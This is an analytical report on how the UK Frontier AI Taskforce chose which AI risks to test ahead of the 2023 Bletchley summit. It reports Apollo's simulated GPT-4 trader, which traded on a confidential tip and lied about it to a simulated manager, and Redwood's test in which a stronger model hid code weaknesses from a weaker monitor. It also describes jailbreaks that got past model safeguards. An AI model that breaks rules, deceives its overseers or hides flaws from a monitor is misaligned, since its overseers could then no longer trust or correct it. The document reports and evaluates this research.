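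Two officials at the summit shared the concern about who was missing. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reports that Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, called inclusivity the most important issue in the discussion she had chaired. The Dutch digital minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, asked for more unions, workers and "ordinary people" at future summits.

### The Lords ask for a different balance

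The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had questioned Hogarth, published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, after hearing from 41 expert witnesses about the next three years. Its members supported the government's overall approach but wrote that it had "recently pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

The peers' complaint differed from the unions'. They wanted more attention to near-term risks, but also more support for British companies and universities, because they feared the UK would fall behind other countries. They called for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models, arguing that it would be "naïve" to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

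Their judgements on particular risks support some of the Taskforce's priorities better than others:

- Cyber: the peers thought the most immediate security danger was that language models make existing crimes easier and cheaper, and they wanted faster action on cybersecurity.
- Disinformation: they put this beside cybersecurity as an immediate security risk, though the government had left misinformation out of the summit's main scope.
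- Catastrophe: they thought an event with more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage unlikely within three years. But nobody had agreed on warning signs for one, and they called this a blind spot that needed immediate attention. That is a good reason to test models on biology.
- Human extinction: they considered concerns about a global threat to human life exaggerated. This weakens the case for making loss of control one of only two main subjects at a summit, though people could also lose control of AI in less drastic ways.

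A government witness had already conceded part of the criticism during the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry. The witness said that much of the government's message had been about safety because of its work on the Taskforce and the summit, and wished the government could talk about innovation with equal emphasis.

In her formal reply on 17 April, Donelan maintained that the balance was right. She cited more than £3.5 billion of government investment in AI since 2014, of which £100 million, about 3 per cent, was for AISI. These figures show that safety testing had not taken over the budget, but because the total covers a decade, they don't show whether the government's attention had recently changed, as the peers argued.

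On near-term risks, Donelan again said the work was divided among different bodies, but this time she was more specific about which ones. The Home Office dealt with election security, fraud, terrorism and child sexual abuse, and social media companies would soon have legal duties to remove illegal misinformation. The central risk function promised in the white paper now kept a register of immediate and catastrophic risks, including bias. On mandatory tests, she agreed that some binding rules would eventually be necessary but refused to rush into legislation.

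She also wrote that the first stage of AISI's evaluations would cover societal harms as well as misuse and loss of control, as the government's discussion paper had the previous October. In a letter on 16 May, Donelan (2024) described AISI's work as "sociotechnical", meaning that it dealt with people and institutions as well as the technology. The government had left societal harms out of the summit's main scope but kept them in its testing programme. Donelan did not say how AISI would divide its staff or money among the three areas.

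## The October risk papers and Sunak's Royal Society speech

On 26 October 2023, six days before the Bletchley summit opened, the government released three papers on the risks of AI, and Sunak gave a speech about them at the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. The papers and speech are the closest the government came to an official comparison of the risks while the Taskforce existed, but they put different risks first. In the paper that drew on intelligence, officials put digital threats such as hacking at the top, while Sunak began with chemical and biological weapons.

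The UK government's press release for that day, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, described the papers as a single report that drew on sources including intelligence assessments. Its descriptions of the three parts mentioned intelligence only for Annex B. Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that the government had published previously classified information, but did not say which parts. Sunak called the papers "our analysis", although the discussion paper and Annex A both have a disclaimer that they are not government policy.

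### The discussion paper

The longest of the three papers, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". The government wrote that it had focused on evidence for the risks, so the paper is better read as a case for research than as a neutral estimate of danger, although it often mentions experts who disagreed.

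The government discussed societal harms, then misuse, then loss of control, without ranking them. Under misuse, it covered biology and chemistry, then cyber-attacks, then disinformation. It said it had picked only a few examples and did not mean to play down the others. It wrote that the "overarching risk" was that people would lose trust in AI and so lose its benefits. Ministers had made a similar argument in April for making models safe.

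On chemical and biological weapons, the UK government reported that models could tailor scientific explanations to the user, give some help with designing and troubleshooting experiments, and send instructions to laboratory robots. It judged that existing systems had a limited effect on security and expected the effect to grow. Models might also make it easier to use biological design tools, which are narrower AI systems that can, for example, generate new proteins. Developers often release these tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to add.

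These predictions include an admission that studies had not controlled for web search. That omission weakens the predictions, because nobody could say whether a better model would add to a small effect or a large one.

Six of the 16 footnotes on biology and chemistry cite a report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, that had not yet come out. The government relied on it both for the alarming claim that people could exploit models' laboratory instructions and for the reassuring one that significant barriers to new laboratory work remained. Readers could not check either claim that day.

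The evidence on cyber-attacks was broader. Criminals were already using AI to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted and to gather information on targets. Users of hacking forums claimed that ChatGPT helped them rewrite malware quickly in other programming languages, and security researchers had used AI to create viruses that changed over time to avoid detection. Even so, the government judged that current models gave attackers limited help, because the models often invented facts or gave unhelpful answers.

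Much of this came from demonstrations, company reports and news articles rather than controlled tests. The government's example of a wholly new technique was malware that behaves harmlessly until it detects its intended victim. That example came from a 2018 conference presentation, four years before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about frontier models. The government was unsure whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI, though it thought defence might lag in the short term.

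The government had much less evidence about autonomous replication. It conceded that no existing system could do it, and otherwise reported only that recent research had found agents able to do some of the relevant tasks. This appears to refer to the work of ARC Evals, which the government cited by name in its pages on cyber-attacks. Those pages listed autonomous replication among the behaviours "of particular concern" in systems that might one day carry out attacks by themselves.

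That passage may help explain how autonomy came to be tested alongside hacking and biological weapons, a question Hogarth's evidence to the Lords had left open. A model that can break into computers could use the same skill to obtain money and computing power for itself, so a government worried about cyber-attacks also has a reason to care about replication. But the paper came out seven weeks after the Taskforce announced its partnership with ARC Evals, and it doesn't show that anyone in the Taskforce had reasoned this way in the summer.

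The government had more evidence on manipulation, another ability that might help an AI system escape control. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that had a built-in opinion, and afterwards they were considerably more likely to report agreeing with that opinion. In simple deception games, larger models lied more persuasively than smaller ones. Users of a companion chatbot based on GPT-3 quickly came to trust it. These findings don't show that a model could escape human control by persuading people. But none of the Taskforce's 11 partners had a stated role on persuasion, though manipulation would have come before replication if the Taskforce had chosen its areas by the amount of evidence in this paper.

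### Annex B and the probability yardstick

The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is much shorter and comes closest to a ranking. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images or other content, and leaves out military uses.

British intelligence analysts use a fixed set of terms for probability, called the yardstick, because a word like "unlikely" means different things to different readers. Each term stands for a range of probabilities. According to the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*, analysts avoid exact percentages because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 per cent would look too precise. The yardstick appears at the end of Annex B, so readers can match its terms to the judgements.

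| Term | Probability | A judgement in Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Physical supply chains will still impede the use of generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals will adopt generative AI as fast as the general population |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Physical security risks will rise as AI becomes part of infrastructure |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Generative AI will speed up some other technologies, such as biotechnology |
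| Unlikely | 25–35% | Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking by 2025 |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models will overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 |
| Remote chance | 0–5% | None |

On the yardstick, "unlikely" in the judgement on hacking means roughly a one-in-three or one-in-four chance that within about two years a machine could carry out a whole attack without human help. A chance that high would justify testing for it, though many people would read "unlikely" as a dismissal.

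The UK government judged digital risks to be the most likely and most damaging up to 2025. These included cyber-attacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images. It expected that, as more people adopted generative AI, risks to politics and society, such as the deception of whole populations, would become just as significant. Physical risks would probably rise, mainly because organisations would build AI into more physical systems. Overall, the government judged generative AI more likely to amplify existing threats than to create new ones.

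Weapons came last in a list of six significant risks, under the heading "weapon instruction", though the list may not have been in order of importance. Analysts thought that AI could assemble knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks, but that attackers would still have to buy components, make equipment and learn practical skills that people rarely write down. They noted that these barriers had been falling and that AI could make them fall faster. The list does not give the probability that somebody would use AI in such an attack.

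The UK government's discussion paper warned that current AI systems posed a particular risk where biological and chemical supply chains already had weaknesses. A supplier's checks may stop an attacker who needs a controlled material, but a model could help him find a supplier with weaker checks. Supply chains could then still impede attackers, but less effectively. A good biological test would therefore look at whether a model helps people obtain materials as well as whether it can explain how to use them.

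Annex B firmly supports the choice of cyber but gives much weaker support to the choice of biology. It does not support the choice of autonomy, in the sense of an AI system escaping control, which is not among its six risks. It also suggests that disinformation deserved more attention than the Taskforce gave it.

### Annex A and five versions of 2030

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* looks further ahead. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote it after consulting more than 50 experts. GO-Science built five scenarios for 2030 from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

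| Scenario | How autonomous AI becomes | What happens to human control |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source agents plan and carry out complex tasks | Some agents hijack data and computing power to reach their goals; terrorists try to use the tools to develop bioweapons |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Specialised systems work with less oversight | Operators trust the systems, and the harm comes from lost jobs and biased decisions |
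| AI "Wild West" | Moderate progress, mostly in generating content | Authorities cannot keep up with fraud, voice cloning and other misuse |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company's system sets its own sub-goals with little or no oversight | Evaluators cannot tell whether it is hiding abilities because it recognises the test |
| AI disappoints | Semi-autonomous agents, in limited use | People still supervise closely, though misuse and errors cause harm |

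GO-Science presented these scenarios as plausible futures for testing policies, not as predictions, and gave none of them a probability. It deliberately excluded new government action and also left out any largely benign future. The lack of a benign scenario therefore isn't evidence that the experts expected things to go badly.

People do not permanently lose control of AI in any of the five scenarios. In the knife-edge scenario, which comes closest, testers might pass a dangerous system as safe. Bioweapons appear only in the first scenario, where the danger comes from highly capable agents that anyone can download. Cyber-attacks or online fraud appear in more of the scenarios.

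The UK government wrote that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI, but that many experts thought it very unlikely and saw few plausible routes to it. To pose such a threat, an AI system would need some control over weapons, finance or something equally important, and it would have to defeat people's attempts to stop it. Experts' estimates of when the first artificial general intelligence would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some expected it never to arrive. GO-Science warned that many of those predicting an early arrival had a commercial interest in it.

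The experts agreed more about which abilities would be worrying. They named autonomy, evading shutdown or oversight (including by self-replication), cooperating with other capable AI systems, situational awareness and self-improvement. This list matches the Taskforce's work with ARC Evals and Apollo Research more closely than anything else in the three papers. But Shevlane and colleagues had named several of the same abilities in May, so the government may have been repeating the field's common view rather than reaching its own. GO-Science also noted that there were no universally agreed measures for these abilities.

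In Annex A, GO-Science wrote that reducing today's risks would probably be good preparation for future ones, and that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". The summit's critics could have cited this, and a few days later civil society attendees at Bletchley made much the same case for enforcing existing law first. The Taskforce could reply that misuse was not an unpredictable future risk. That is fair for cyber-attacks, less so for biology, and hard to defend for autonomous replication.

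GO-Science published the fuller report behind the scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*, in April 2025. In July 2026 it issued a new set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which runs from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off" (Global Government Forum, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*, 2026). GO-Science wrote that departments had used the old scenarios widely, which is evidence that they later influenced policy, but not that they played any part in choosing the first tests.

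### What Sunak put first

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, told his audience that the reports gave "a stark warning". He then went through the dangers in this order:

1. AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons.
2. Terrorist groups could use it to spread fear and destruction on a greater scale.
3. Criminals could exploit it for cyber-attacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse.
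4. In the "most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely.

In his speech, Sunak listed cyber-attacks third, alongside several other crimes, although officials had put digital risks first in Annex B. His list omits bias and job losses. The order may simply have suited a speech, with a vivid danger at the start and the strangest one at the end, where he had room to explain it. It doesn't follow likelihood, because terrorist use of AI comes before everyday crime, or severity, because the loss of all human control comes last.

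Sunak qualified his warning about loss of control. He said that people did not need to be "losing sleep" over it, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He gave no such caveats about weapons. "Could make it easier" is a defensible summary of the papers, but it leaves out the main reasons for doubt. His own officials were almost certain that supply chains would go on impeding sophisticated attacks, and researchers had yet to compare chatbots properly with a search engine.

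Sunak came closest to a rule for setting priorities when he justified acting on the risk of losing control of AI. He said that however unlikely such risks were, the consequences would be "incredibly serious", and that leaders had to listen when the developers themselves gave warnings. He quoted the extinction statement from May in support. The argument from severity is reasonable, but the appeal to the developers' warnings is weaker because he was about to call their judgement unreliable.

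Sunak then said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the companies developing it. He argued that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework", because they did not always understand what their models might become capable of and were competing to build the best ones quickly. The Frontier AI Taskforce had used the same phrase on 7 September. His claim that only developers were testing for safety was too broad, because ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude, and the Taskforce had been paying outside firms for evaluation work since July.

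The argument is still reasonable without the exaggeration, because a company that finds a dangerous ability in its own model may have to delay a product, which gives it a reason not to look very hard. But the same reasoning supports independent testing for every risk. Companies also test their own models for bias, and a university or a charity could check those results. The argument therefore can't explain why a government team would start with biology and hacking.

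Sunak also argued that only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and that only nation states had the power and legitimacy to keep people safe. Donelan repeated the first point to the Lords a week later. This argument supports prioritising biological weapons and serious cyber-attacks, where testers may need secret knowledge of real attackers. It gives little support for prioritising autonomous replication, since ARC Evals had already tested for that.

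Sunak offered testing partly as an alternative to new law. Britain would not "rush to regulate", he said, because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. This reasoning applies much better to new abilities in new models than to bias in lending or recruitment, which people already understood well enough to legislate against. A government that preferred testing to regulation would give more attention to dangers that testing could clarify. Sunak did promise that the new AI Safety Institute would examine all the risks, including bias and misinformation.

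### Likelihood, severity and evidence

The table compares the papers. The likelihood and severity entries come from the papers themselves, while the last column includes a judgement of how strong their evidence was.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Strength of evidence in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attack | Among the most likely risks to 2025 (Annex B) | Among the most damaging to 2025 (Annex B) | Moderate: criminals already used AI, but the uplift was limited |
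| Chemical and biological weapons | No probability given; supply chains a barrier (Annex B) | No estimate; Sunak named it first | Weak: no controlled comparison with web search |
| Disinformation | Rising as more people adopt AI (Annex B) | Political and social risks to become as significant as digital ones (Annex B) | Moderate: some use in real campaigns, several experiments |
| Bias | Already happening (discussion paper) | Profound for people refused jobs, loans or care (discussion paper) | Strong: researchers had found it repeatedly in existing models |
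| Loss of control | Disputed; many experts thought it very low (discussion paper and Annex A) | Possibly permanent and catastrophic (discussion paper) | Very weak: partial abilities only, and no system able to replicate |

Cyber-attacks were near the top for both likelihood and damage, and the evidence was reasonable, so making them a priority needed no special argument. Ministers may have put severity ahead of likelihood only for chemical and biological weapons and loss of control.

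They could have done so rationally. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious AI-assisted cyber-attack is 50 times as likely in a given year as an AI-assisted biological attack. The two then deserve equal concern if the biological attack would do 50 times as much damage. The release of a contagious disease might easily do 50 times as much damage as a cyber-attack that closed a hospital's computers for a week, but it might not do 50 times as much as one that shut down a national power grid in winter.

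No official published a calculation of this kind, and the October papers do not contain the numbers for one. The severity explanation has better support from more than three months after the papers, when Hogarth gave large-scale harm as the reason for concentrating AISI's misuse work on chem-bio and cyber. However, the same reason could have been given for several other risks, unless "harm" mainly meant deaths and physical destruction.

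Timing may matter as much as severity. The judgements in Annex B stop at 2025, while the Taskforce was preparing to test models that companies had not yet finished. The UK government wrote that the increase in risk from AI speeding up other technologies, including biotechnology, would probably come after 2025. Officials could therefore agree that biological attacks were a lesser danger for the next two years and still want the tests ready before the danger grew. The same reasoning applies to autonomous abilities, which were even further off.

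Likelihood and expected growth do not explain why disinformation received less attention. Analysts expected political and social risks to catch up with digital ones as adoption spread, so disinformation was both a near-term danger and a growing one. Ministers may have seen it as less deadly, but that reasoning does not appear in these papers.

### Whether the papers came before the choice

The published papers cannot have guided the first choices, because they appeared seven weeks after the Taskforce named its first six partners and 13 weeks after Trail of Bits began its cyber contract. But governments circulate drafts long before they publish, so officials may have had drafts by July or August. The documents contain some clues about what officials had by then.

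GO-Science consulted experts for Annex A between April and September 2023, starting before the government appointed Hogarth. Officials from GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence contributed, as did Alex van Someren, who later joined the Taskforce's advisory board. Early findings could have reached Hogarth's team through any of these people. Hogarth's team could also have influenced the annex, because the contributors included an adviser to Apollo Research, which the Taskforce announced as a partner in October.

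Annex B is harder to date. One chart compares how fast various apps reached 100 million users and includes Threads, which Meta launched in July 2023, so work on the chart continued until at least that month. Annex B also refers to "the next 18 months". Counting back from the start of 2025 gives July 2023, but counting forward from publication gives April 2025, which also fits a forecast "to 2025". Either way, analysts may well have been writing the annex at about the time DSIT hired Trail of Bits.

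The discussion paper is the least likely of the October papers to have guided the Taskforce's choices. One footnote records that a writer consulted DeepMind's website on 27 September, 20 days after the Taskforce announced its partners, and another cites Annex B as a finished document. But the footnotes don't show when the writing began, and most of the text could be months older. Bengio and Christiano reviewed the paper and sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, so many of the same ideas would have reached both projects anyway.

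The papers' content is a better test than their dates of whether a draft set the Taskforce's agenda, and neither paper alone predicts the combination of priorities the Taskforce chose. If a draft of Annex B had set the agenda, the Taskforce would probably have started with cyber, as it did, but followed it with disinformation or fraud instead of biology. If a draft of Annex A had set it, autonomy and situational awareness would have been prominent from the start. But in September the Taskforce gave no argument for testing autonomy, and it took on deception only in October.

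Hogarth described the papers' purpose as grounding the summit's discussion in evidence and starting a conversation about risk. He did not claim that they had set the Taskforce's programme. They look like a public explanation of priorities already in place, written by people who had been thinking about the same dangers at the same time. Earlier intelligence work may well have also shaped the decision to prioritise cyber, since the published assessment supports it so strongly. The only intelligence-based assessment the government released ranks biology much lower, so the case for biology must have come mainly from elsewhere, perhaps from the warnings Hogarth said he had received from AI researchers.

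## The summit deadline and the demonstrations at Bletchley

The Bletchley summit opened on 1 November 2023 with a series of demonstrations by the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its third progress report, the Taskforce said it had wanted to ground the discussion in evidence. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute described a more modest purpose, which was to show a broad audience the state of the field and "not to present robust evaluations research". The summit date explains much of the difference between these descriptions, but less of the Taskforce's choice of risks.

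### Nineteen weeks

Hogarth was appointed on 18 June, 136 days before the summit opened. When the Frontier AI Taskforce published its first progress report on 7 September, only 55 days remained, and it was still working out the scope of its research programme. Ten researchers working from mid-September to the summit would have provided about 70 person-weeks. Even a team of 30 would have had only about 210 to divide among four subjects.

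A controlled uplift study would have taken most of the 19 weeks. A rough schedule, using invented but reasonable durations, would allow three weeks to design the tasks, four for an ethics review, four to recruit a few hundred novices, two to run the sessions, and three for experts to score the results without knowing who had used a model. That comes to 16 weeks. To finish by 1 November, the Taskforce would have had to start by 12 July, when it had almost no researchers. Practical laboratory work would have taken longer still.

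The ethics review may have been the hardest part to speed up. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute wrote that it was still developing processes for ethical oversight and data protection in research with human participants. It was describing its studies of AI's effects on society, but a trial in which novices attempt a stand-in for a dangerous task would need at least as much oversight.

The Taskforce could have sponsored a small controlled comparison before the deadline if it had begun early. RAND had interim findings from a study of attack planning of that size by October, though it already had some groundwork in place that summer.

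A demonstration requires much less than a controlled study. The presenter has to find one case that works, record it, and explain it, without recruiting a comparison group or measuring how often the case would fail. Two days before the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce announced that its demonstrations would be ten minutes long. It was open about hoping they would raise awareness of the risks and of the need for coordinated action before more capable systems arrived.

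### What the Taskforce showed

The demonstrations covered misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Some of the content came from outside partners' own research, some from joint work, and some from inside government. The AI Safety Institute later summarised the demonstrations on society and autonomous systems. For misuse, it described the research done before the summit but did not specify which results the delegates saw.

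For the cyber research, experts at Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks, such as finding a weakness or getting data out of a network, and scored language models on each task against the performance of experts. They concluded that the models of the day might make a novice more capable or faster at a limited number of tasks. This conclusion rests on expert judgement, because nobody measured how novices did without a model. The example that AISI chose to publish involved disinformation rather than hacking. A model invented a highly convincing social media persona that could be used to spread disinformation, and it could have produced thousands more with little effort.

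AISI also reported that models and web search often gave users about the same information, though models were sometimes faster. It added that in some cases a model's coaching might help more than a search engine. AISI did not say how many people took part, which subjects were covered or who judged the answers, so the comparison can't count as a measurement of uplift.

The finding on safeguards is firmer, since one successful attempt is enough to show that a safeguard can fail. Working with Faculty, the Taskforce used basic prompting to get past models' safeguards immediately and obtain help with a task that had both legitimate and harmful uses. More sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours, and sometimes the safeguards never reacted at all. But the government had announced in October that Faculty would study how far models could help a novice cause harm. In its account, AISI credits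 the company only with work on safeguards and reports no result from it on help to novices.

Biology got very little space. AISI's only specific biological result was a rise in scores on 101 microbiology questions, measured by its own staff. Its account of the misuse research does not mention Gryphon Scientific, whose contract ran until more than two weeks after the summit, so that work may not have been ready. AISI gave no separate summary of the demonstration on unpredictable progress, and the microbiology scores are the closest thing it published to one. They illustrate that topic poorly, because a steady rise in exam marks is what one would expect from models that were improving predictably.

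The most careful experiment tested for bias. The AI Safety Institute created profiles of imaginary teenagers and set up a language model as a friend who recommends a career. It then changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations and compared the answers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 per cent of the time and a historian 4 per cent. When the parents were less affluent, the figures were 13 and 74 per cent.

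This was a controlled comparison in an area that ministers had mostly left out of the summit's scope. Testers had time to run it because it needed no human participants. They could ask a model the same question repeatedly, changing one detail while keeping everything else the same. However, AISI published only one example, with no average across the profiles, and nobody knows whether a real teenager would take the advice.

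The Taskforce also repeated an earlier study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues, using the same prompts on a wider range of newer models and taking the first 12 images from each. The newer models produced better pictures but still reproduced stereotypes. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

The Taskforce's material on loss of control came from three partners. ARC Evals supplied some unpublished work and the phishing attack on a student that its agent had failed to complete. Redwood Research tested whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. The stronger model hid weaknesses in code it wrote, and the weaker model missed about half of them. The September progress report did not describe Redwood's role, so this is the first clear evidence that Redwood worked on loss of control.

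How serious it is to miss half of the hidden weaknesses depends on how many chances the supervisor gets to catch one. If each weakness had an independent one-in-two chance of escaping notice, three in a row would all escape only one time in eight, and a developer who caught one could stop using the model. Missing half is worrying where a single missed weakness would be enough to cause serious damage.

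### Apollo's simulated trader

The demonstration that attracted the most press attention came from Apollo Research, which had joined the Taskforce's list of partners two days earlier. Members of the Taskforce presented it, according to the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers*. Apollo had set up GPT-4 as a trading agent for a fictional company in a simulated, text-only environment. The agent was told that insider trading was illegal. It then received messages about the company's poor finances and a tip about a merger that was not yet public.

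According to the AI Safety Institute, the agent bought the stock in 70 per cent of runs. When a simulated manager asked whether it had known about the merger, the agent often answered falsely, after writing in a private notepad that it was better not to admit this. Nobody had told it to break the rule or conceal anything.

Apollo's staged scenario showed that a model trained to be helpful and honest can deceive its user without being asked to, which a developer might previously have disputed. It did not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. The 70 per cent is a rate within one situation, which researchers had built to put pressure on the model, so a bank that deployed GPT-4 could not use it to estimate its own risk. AISI wrote that the work demonstrated a single example and supported no conclusion about how likely such behaviour was in the real world. The agent used a forbidden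 method to pursue the goal it had been given, and did not try to escape anybody's control.

Public accounts of the demonstration tended to omit those qualifications. Fortune (2023) reported that a bot had decided to commit insider trading and lie to its user "because it thought the risk was worth it". Apollo Research's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) described the behaviour as occurring "consistently", a strong word for something that happened in seven runs out of ten. A fuller technical report followed, which Apollo later presented at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. The report allowed readers to check the method, but delegates at Bletchley had seen only the ten-minute presentation.

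### How much access the companies had given

None of the demonstrations that AISI has described needed special access to a model. Apollo used GPT-4, which was already on sale, and Trail of Bits assessed what AISI called "currently deployed" models. This was fortunate, because the companies' June promise of access had produced little.

Sunak had obtained the promise in person from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The government and the companies had negotiated its wording but not the technical details, and a small team in Downing Street had to work out what it meant. In the week of the announcement, GovAI, an AI policy research group, warned in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that nobody had yet put the pledge into practice. It also doubted that early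 access alone would give the government enough information.

The government first asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, its researchers could have studied a model on their own computers instead of only sending it messages. The companies refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would make it harder to refuse others. TIME reported that officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and that they privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

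The government was more confident about getting access to AI companies' models than it had reason to be. In its September report, the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that the companies had committed to "deep model access". Three weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023) cited a *Financial Times* report that officials were still negotiating to examine how the models worked internally. The companies feared exposing trade secrets or attracting hackers, and no law required them to agree. On 30 October, the Taskforce was still "working in collaboration" with them to secure access.

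Even access through a chat interface was a problem, because if the tests ran on a company's computers, its staff could watch them and perhaps adjust the model to pass. The government and the companies eventually agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not require individual testers to identify themselves, but it is unclear whether they had settled this by November. There is no public evidence that the Taskforce had tested an unreleased model by the time of the summit. It first announced in its third progress report that such testing had begun.

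### What the roundtables concluded

Delegates spent the rest of the first day in eight roundtables, four on kinds of risk and four on what companies, governments and scientists should do. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarised the points from each, after discussion with the chairs. On the four kinds of risk, it recorded the following:

| Roundtable | Chair | Main conclusion |
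|---|---|---|
| Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister | GPT-4 and its equivalents make cyber, biological and chemical attacks slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers, and the risk will grow |
| Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Future systems will very likely go on surprising people, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release |
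| Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister | People can control current systems fairly easily, but there is not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future ones |
| Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford Cyber Policy Institute | AI systems already known pose an existential threat to democracy, human rights and equality |

The roundtable on society used more alarmed language about existing systems than any other, including the one on loss of control. Teo's loss-of-control group discussed stronger remedies, including a possible pause in some aspects of frontier development, but for a danger it considered to be in the future.

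Champagne's group was more certain than the evidence allowed. Trail of Bits had concluded something close to "slightly easier" about hacking, but no controlled study supported even that claim for biological and chemical weapons.

Schaake's group wanted evaluations to include measures of harm to society and to take account of how people use a model in practice, since a fixed set of questions misses much of that. The scientists' roundtable, which Angela McLean chaired, wanted developers to be responsible for proving their models safe, with scientists designing the tests. Delegates discussing national policy noted that governments still had to work out what the new British and American institutes would do.

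The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) described misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", but it also recorded a "range of views" about which risks should come first. Many participants wanted current harms tackled with the same urgency as those at the frontier, and several raised interference in elections. About 150 people had seen or heard of the demonstrations and read the government's papers, but they left without agreeing on how to rank the risks.

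A week later Paul Scully, the minister for technology, told Parliament that attendees had reached their view of the pressing risks "informed by demonstrations" from the Taskforce (Scully, 2023, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*). His own department had organised the summit. The chairs' summaries do not mention the demonstrations or anybody changing their mind because of them. The organisers had already put the three risks that delegates found most pressing at the centre of the agenda.

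### The declaration and the testing agreement

The summit produced two main texts with different supporters. On the first day, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed to one of them, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*. It covered risks in general terms and committed the signatories to build a shared scientific understanding of them. It said developers of unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans to measure harmful capabilities, "in particular to prevent misuse and issues of control". This matches the Taskforce's priorities, but it is not independent support for them, because Britain had chaired the summit and set its scope.

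The second text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists a much smaller group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China was not listed. The participants agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Governments planned to build their own testing capacity and share results with other countries where they could do so safely. AISI's first milestone was to have its evaluations ready for models due in 2024.

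In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) called this a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. He welcomed the companies' decision to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain had, which suggests they had already granted some access, but he did not describe it. In his Royal Society speech he had begun his warnings with weapons, but this time he mentioned bias and misinformation first, then misuse, then losing control of AI completely.

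The text is weaker than the speech. It is a statement by the chair of what participants recognised and planned, and it does not list models, set a timetable, define access or specify consequences for a model that does badly. Axios's *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when. UKTN (2023) could not tell whether the agreement was binding, and the Labour Party promised a binding requirement if it won power. Delegates had discussed tougher rules, such as presuming a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, but left them for later summits.

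By January 2025, companies had let AISI test at least three models before release, including Google's Gemini Ultra and OpenAI's o1, according to TIME. Compliance was uneven at first. In 2024, a Center for AI Safety newsletter cited a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had given access before a release. The arrangement still has no legal force, and in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator with power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

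### Whether the deadline narrowed the agenda

The summit plausibly pushed the Taskforce towards a few subjects. With eight weeks left, the team had reason to use partners who already had results, and ARC Evals, Redwood and Apollo were all working on AI systems that people might fail to control. It also had reason to prefer examples that ministers could follow, and a ten-minute demonstration of an AI system breaking the law and concealing it would hold their attention better than a table of error rates. Hogarth had told the Lords that he wanted something concrete on national security to show at the summit, so he had the deadline in mind when he set the order of work.

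The demonstrations fit this explanation poorly. They treated societal harm as a separate subject, and the Taskforce's staff built a new career-advice test for it when they could have used an existing benchmark. A team dropping subjects to save time would probably have dropped societal harm. The Taskforce also kept biology as a priority, although it was slow to test and produced the least for the summit, at least among the results AISI later published.

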